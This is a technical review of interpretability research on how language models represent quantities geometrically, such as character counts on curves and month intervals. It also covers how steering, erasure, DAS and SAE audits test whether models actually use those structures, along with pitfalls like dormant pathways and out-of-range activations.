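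For example, if both quantities lie on a circle with 2 degrees per character, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head turns the count by 16 degrees, the two line up exactly and the score is 1. The same turn lines up a count of 92 with a width of 100, so one matrix detects "eight characters left" for every width. This would be impossible if the quantities lay on a straight line, because the score would be a multiple of count times width and would keep rising with the count instead of peaking.

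The peak on this circle is so broad that the score is still 0.91 with 20 characters left. The model's real curve bends through more dimensions, which separates nearby counts better, much as extra circles do in modular addition. The model also combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range.

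Several interventions support this account:

- **Removing the curve's subspace.** Ablating the dimensions that hold the character count substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a line break.
- **Moving along the curve.** Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another, within just six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters left.
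- **Distracting the heads.** Some of the heads that find the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew their attention away and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only moderate effects.

The evidence for the turn itself comes from the head's weights and from measurements of how its attention varies with the space left. This evidence is more direct than the shape of the activations alone, because the weights specify what the head does with that shape.

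Such a turn is possible only if a single linear map moves every point on the curve forward by the same number of steps. Gurnee and colleagues point out that winding curves generally don't have such a map. Curves built from sine and cosine waves do, and the model's curve is close to this kind. As with other changes of coordinates, stretching the circle into an ellipse would change the angles between the points, but the calculation would still work if the head's weights changed to match. The head therefore depends on how the points relate under linear maps rather than on their particular Euclidean angles.

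Other properties of the curve have no such role. The cosine similarity between distant counts alternates between negative and positive as the gap between them grows. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this ripple to fitting many points into few dimensions. The model still works despite the resulting false matches, because attention gives the most weight to the highest scores.

In the last step, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces. If the space left lies along (1, 0) and the word's length along (0, 1), a component that reads along (1, −1) gets their difference, which is negative when the word doesn't fit. On real text, a flat boundary of this kind, calculated from averages, separated places with line breaks from places without them fairly well (a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing). The right angle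 here doesn't mean the two quantities are unrelated, because it keeps them separate so that a later component can combine them.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several openly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2, which is poor at predicting line breaks, had a much less regular curve. T-Tech ran no interventions, so these results are evidence that the curve exists in other models, but not of how those models use it. Every line in the test data was 150 characters wide, and the stronger models' curves completed one turn in about 155 characters, so the line length may have influenced their shape.

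### Where a shape came from and whether the model uses it

The circle in modular addition came from the task, while word co-occurrence alone can put the months on a circle. The months' circle could still be functional, because later layers can use any regularity in their input, whatever its origin. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a pattern matches co-activation in the data, but this test only identifies the pattern's origin, so it can't show whether the network computes with it.

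Calendar circles show why the two questions need separate tests. In the steering experiment described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B made little use of its weekday circle when predicting times of day. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. They had the same model fill in the missing date in sentences that equate two intervals. For example, if the time from 13 January to 13 March equals the time from 13 May to the missing date, the answer falls in July. The model has to infer the interval from the first two months and add it to the third.

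They ran every combination of the three months and split the last token's activation into parts. One part depends on the first two months jointly. To get it, they averaged over the third month, then subtracted the overall mean and the separate effect of each of the first two months. The remainder is an interaction, like the AB term for two binary features. They calculated the corresponding part for each of the other two pairs, and another for all three months together.

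All three pairwise parts turned out to be organised by the interval between their months, although only the first interval matters for the answer. Control experiments suggested that this organisation can arise simply because the months appear together in the prompt. The three parts thus have similar shapes and probably a similar origin, but ablating them had very different effects:

| Part removed from the last token | Effect on accuracy |
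|---|---|
| First and second month | Large drop, mainly in layers 15–17 |
| Second and third month | Almost none |
| Third and first month | Almost none |
| All three months jointly | Sharp drop from about layer 18 |

The part for all three months became important and organised by the answer at around layer 18. Unlike the pairwise parts, it lost this organisation when Arora and colleagues removed the task from the prompt. Keeping only this part and the mean in the later layers made the model more accurate than it was without any changes, perhaps because the unused parts interfere with the answer.

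They also steered the model by replacing the average vector for one interval with that for another, and the answer moved by the corresponding number of months. Vectors from a version of the task about hours also worked in the months task, so the model seems to represent the interval in a form that isn't specific to months. This is strong evidence that the model uses the interval, but weaker evidence that it uses a circle, because replacing one average with another would work just as well if the twelve averages were arranged randomly.

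Origin and use can combine in all four ways:

| | Later layers use it | Later layers make little use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Probably from co-occurrence | Interval between the first and second months | Interval between the second and third months |
| From learning the task | Five circles in modular addition | A sixth circle in the same network's embeddings |

Nanda and colleagues found six prominent frequencies in their network's embeddings, each corresponding to a circle, but only five played a significant part in later computation.

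### Edits that work in reverse

Even when a model uses a shape, moving a point along it may not have the obvious effect. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A mechanical limit stops the arm's wrist just short of a full turn. The activations for the wrist's angle likewise form an open arc. The ends of the arc are far apart, even though the wrist positions they represent differ by only 14 degrees.

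When the researchers shifted the activation along this arc, the wrist turned in the opposite direction by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. Repeating the edit at every step increased this opposite turn to roughly the full size of the edit. This makes sense if the arc represents the wrist's current angle. For example, if the wrist is at 40 degrees and should be at 60, an edit that changes the represented angle to 60 stops the model from commanding the remaining 20-degree turn.

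The gripper worked differently. The researchers searched for vectors that would flip its command between open and closed, so it is unsurprising that the vectors they found do this. But these vectors also lined up with the axis that separates open and closed states in ordinary activations, which suggests that this axis represents the command. Steering only along that axis also moved the arm's joints.

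Linear probes can read both an estimate of the present state and a command, so a successful probe doesn't show which of the two it is reading. The sign of an intervention's effect depends on which it is, and the shape of the activations doesn't reveal that.

MolmoBot represents distance to the target object along two nearly orthogonal directions (a cosine of 0.04), one for distances under about 15 centimetres and one for longer distances. This is another case where orthogonality doesn't mean that concepts are unrelated, since both directions represent the same quantity.

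### Does superposition leave something out?

Superposition theory describes an activation space by listing its features and when each is active. In this description, the features' exact directions matter little as long as they don't overlap too much. In 2024, some researchers argued that this omits structure that is probably important for computation. If we rebuilt a model's activation space from a perfect list of features but gave each feature a random, nearly orthogonal direction, the list would still include all seven weekdays, but their circular order would be lost. The rebuilt space, they argued, would be less useful to later layers.

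At the time, the main evidence was that weekdays and months are arranged in order and that related SAE features tend to cluster. Neither shows that a model uses the structure. One objection is that correlations between features could explain the structure, and later work on word statistics largely confirmed this for the months of the year. But this explains only where the structure comes from, and the experiments with intervals show that a model can use such structure.

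Another objection is that such shapes might be rare. The search that found the calendar circles covered about 2,000 clusters of SAE features in the language model Mistral-7B, and only the weekdays and months looked clearly meaningful. The researchers judged the clusters by eye from flat projections, so they could have missed more complicated shapes. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a later search that grouped features by when they are active and found many more curves in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat cover opposite ends of one temperature curve. Goodfire adds that finding such shapes is only half the task, and the other half is learning what the network does with them.

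The hardest objection to answer is that a list of features may be complete if it includes the virtual weights between them. Line-breaking is a good test because it has been described both through features and through geometry. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, with about two active at a time. The virtual weights between these features and the line-width features, calculated through the attention head, describe the same comparison as the turning curve.

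On this evidence, the curve adds no computation beyond what is already in the features and weights, but it summarizes many separate connections in one rule. It also explains why the connections follow a pattern, which a list of random directions could not. This summary depends on knowing which quantity the curve represents. Gurnee and colleagues had failed to understand the mechanism with probes alone, and the individual features led them to the curves. They found no comparable shape for the parts of the task that involve word meanings, such as predicting "aluminum" in the first place, and relied on features throughout those parts.

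## How can a dependency suggested by geometry be tested?

Researchers who studied number circles and line breaks knew which quantity to look for, but researchers more often start with two labelled directions and the angle between them. Suppose the write directions for feature A, legal language, and feature B, formal tone, have a cosine of 0.4 in layer 10 of a language model with 4,096 dimensions. Each direction is a difference of means, scaled to length 1. In layer 14, one component detects legal language and another formal tone. The hypothesis is that A makes the model detect B more strongly.

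### Is a cosine of 0.4 unusual?

A cosine of 0.4 is about 26 standard deviations above chance for random directions, but that comparison doesn't account for how unevenly activations spread over the space. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels "legal" and "formal" among the texts and rebuild both vectors many times. If the activations vary mainly, and about equally, along 25 directions, the shuffled cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2, so 0.4 is only two standard deviations above chance.

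Another control is to run the same texts through an untrained copy of the model. If the cosine is again about 0.4, similarity between the texts is enough to explain it. Passing all these controls, like passing the random and nonsense controls for hierarchies, supports only the claim that the trained model's vectors overlap more than the method alone would produce.

Other metrics help locate the overlap. For example, the vectors (0.63, 0.77, 0) and (0.63, 0, 0.77) have a cosine of 0.4 because they share their first coordinate. If the activations' variance along that coordinate is 25 times as large as along the others, whitening lowers the cosine to 0.03. Neither whitening nor the pullback metric, which compares directions by their effects on the model's predictions, can show that A affects B.

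Two feature directions can overlap entirely because the features often occur in the same texts. Suppose the model represents legal language (A) along (1, 0) and formal tone (B) along (0, 1), but 90% of the legal texts are formal, compared with 46% of the others. The difference of means for A is then (1, 0.44), which has a cosine of 0.4 with B. To check, researchers can recompute A from legal and non-legal texts that are equally formal. If the overlap disappears, it came from their choice of texts.

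### From a directed weight to an intervention

If the overlap remains, the next step is to compute the virtual weights in both directions. Suppose A's write direction has an inner product of 0.3 with the read direction of B's detector, while B's write direction has an inner product of −0.05 with that of A's detector. Along the direct path, A should promote B, and B should slightly suppress A. Like any virtual weight, the 0.3 could be interference, and it leaves out paths through other features.

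Researchers can then add A to the model's activations on non-legal texts, at 0.5, 1 and 2 times its usual strength, and remove it from the activations on legal texts. They should also add random directions of the same lengths for comparison.

| Effect on B's detector | What it licenses |
|---|---|
| Its input rises by 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 | A affects B about as the direct path predicts, over this range |
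| Its input rises by much more | Other features or attention probably contribute |
| Its input rises, but its output stays at zero | A threshold blocks the effect on these texts |
| Only the largest addition has an effect | Unusually strong activation of A can affect B |
| Random directions have effects just as large | The effect isn't specific to A |
| Adding A raises B, but removing A doesn't lower it | A can raise B, but B doesn't need A on these texts |

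Repeating the procedure with B tests the opposite direction. If adding or removing B hardly changes A's detector, the evidence supports a dependency of B on A but not of A on B.

Finally, researchers should keep the directions, layers and strengths the same and repeat the test on new texts. If the effect appears in new contracts but not in court transcripts, the claim should be limited to contracts.

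### Steering, erasure and trained subspaces

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of intervention to the representation of whether an answer is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

They first steered Qwen2-7B along the weights of a probe for correctness. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate fell from 0.61 at strength −5 to 0.52 at strength +5. Steering along random or orthogonal directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This shows that the probe's direction can influence the model's answers. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle, and warn that it may combine several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

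Erasure removes the direction instead. In five models, a probe could then detect correct answers no better than chance (it scored 0.48 to 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing). Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for detection, but the probe does the detecting, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly. In theory, erasing one direction is also enough to hide any yes-or-no concept from a linear probe, whether the model uses one dimension for it or eight.

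Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to count dimensions. DAS learns directions along which swapping the activations' components between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. Across the five models, DAS worked best with one to five dimensions. They argue that only this method limits the number of dimensions involved. The exact number is not very informative, though, because Llama-3.2-3B scored almost as well with 32 dimensions (0.935) as with three (0.944).

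Their results also show why fresh inputs should include new kinds of text. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions from the two datasets were nearly orthogonal.

Steering feature A tests whether A can change feature B, and erasing A tests whether B depends on it, as long as researchers measure B's detector or the model's output instead of a new probe. DAS estimates how many dimensions carry the effect. Published claims often go beyond such evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the methods supported.

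### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the expected result through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

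Suppose we run the network on x = 1, but replace the activations' component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the one from x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as if the input were 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the input, still has the value 1. The change in the output comes entirely from the second unit, which no input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave some milk to someone, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Using DAS, the researchers found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 14%. A direction in the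 residual stream passed the same check, with reductions of 141% and 128%. (Above 100%, the average preference reverses.)

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the 47% meaningful because several components share the task, so swapping one need not change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. They argue that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others.

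The most interesting objection concerns the check itself. In the network with three units, the direction (0, 0, 1) plainly carries the input, yet keeping only the part that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling that part to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but it also gives 5 for the disputed direction, and without rescaling both directions fail. The check therefore can't distinguish them here, though it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights discard about three quarters of the dimensions.

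### Activations outside their normal range

Makelov and colleagues' example works because the intervention creates activations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this problem across a wide range of methods and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's strength by up to 15.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how to detect the harmful cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successful interventions had relied on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, when they trained DAS on models whose pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal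 range, 81–100% of its successful interventions got most of their effect from those pathways.

On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far edited activations lie from ordinary ones did worse than guessing at detecting such cases, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen got better results by examining later layers. They limited each later neuron to the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

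In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one grammar task when DAS had to avoid the direction that normally carries the answer. Ordinary interventions may therefore rarely rely on such neurons, but there is reason to be suspicious when a trained search succeeds in an unexpected place. For A and B, limiting the later neurons to their normal range would be a sensible extra control.

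### Compensation and flexible maps

Interventions can also miss a real dependency. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers ablate another component. If removing A leaves B's detector unchanged, researchers should repeat the test while holding the other components at their original values.

Searching too freely carries the opposite risk. DAS usually looks for linear directions, but researchers can also use nonlinear maps to match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In the paper's experiments, such maps passed the swapping test perfectly on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights, which can't do the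 task.

Using only linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that the network represents the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. If A and B seem to interact only under a flexible map, researchers should fit the same kind of map to an untrained model. If it works equally well there, the test provides no evidence about what the trained model learned.

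### Perfect matches that never activate

If A and B come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers should also check that each feature activates when its concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) audited SAEs trained on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Because Bal knew the true directions, Bal could match each one to the SAE's closest write direction, then test the match by ablation and steering.

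In a good SAE, all 22 closest matches to true features had a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never activated when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of the 18 matches above 0.90 were also inactive when the true feature was present. In an earlier run of the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest matches were inactive, but that count includes matches well below 0.90.

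The near-perfect failures occurred because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one direction for each pair. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so both features seemed to have a match. But the SAE's encoder passes only positive values, so it responds to only one member of the pair. Keeping the sign would have exposed these cases before any intervention.

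Steering with the inactive SAE features still worked. Forcing one to a negative value changed the intended feature 310 times as much as the others on average. A direction can therefore be useful for changing a feature even when the SAE never detects it. Bal also audited an SAE for GPT-2 Small, but only seven of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5. One of the seven was inactive, but seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

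### One feature, many effects

A feature can be active and important without having one consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's word scores. If the feature worked like a fixed steering direction, these changes would all point roughly the same way.

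They selected features that were active across tasks such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating. Over three kinds of SAE and four tasks, this gave 239 cases, including some features that appeared in more than one task:

| Geometry of the effects | Cases |
|---|---|
| No defined geometry | 159 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 |
| One consistent direction | 3 |
| A few shared dimensions | 3 |

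"No defined geometry" means that the effects met none of the criteria for a pattern, so the label partly depends on the thresholds chosen. Features with this label can still affect performance. Ablating nine of them together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effects vary because the task requires it. A feature that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another.

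Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more regular. Depending on the SAE, 14–36% of those with enough data had effects with some low-dimensional structure. But only 25 of 10,632 had one consistent direction. All these results come from one layer of one model.

For A and B, researchers should therefore record the effect in each context before averaging, since opposite effects in contracts and courtroom dialogue could cancel out.
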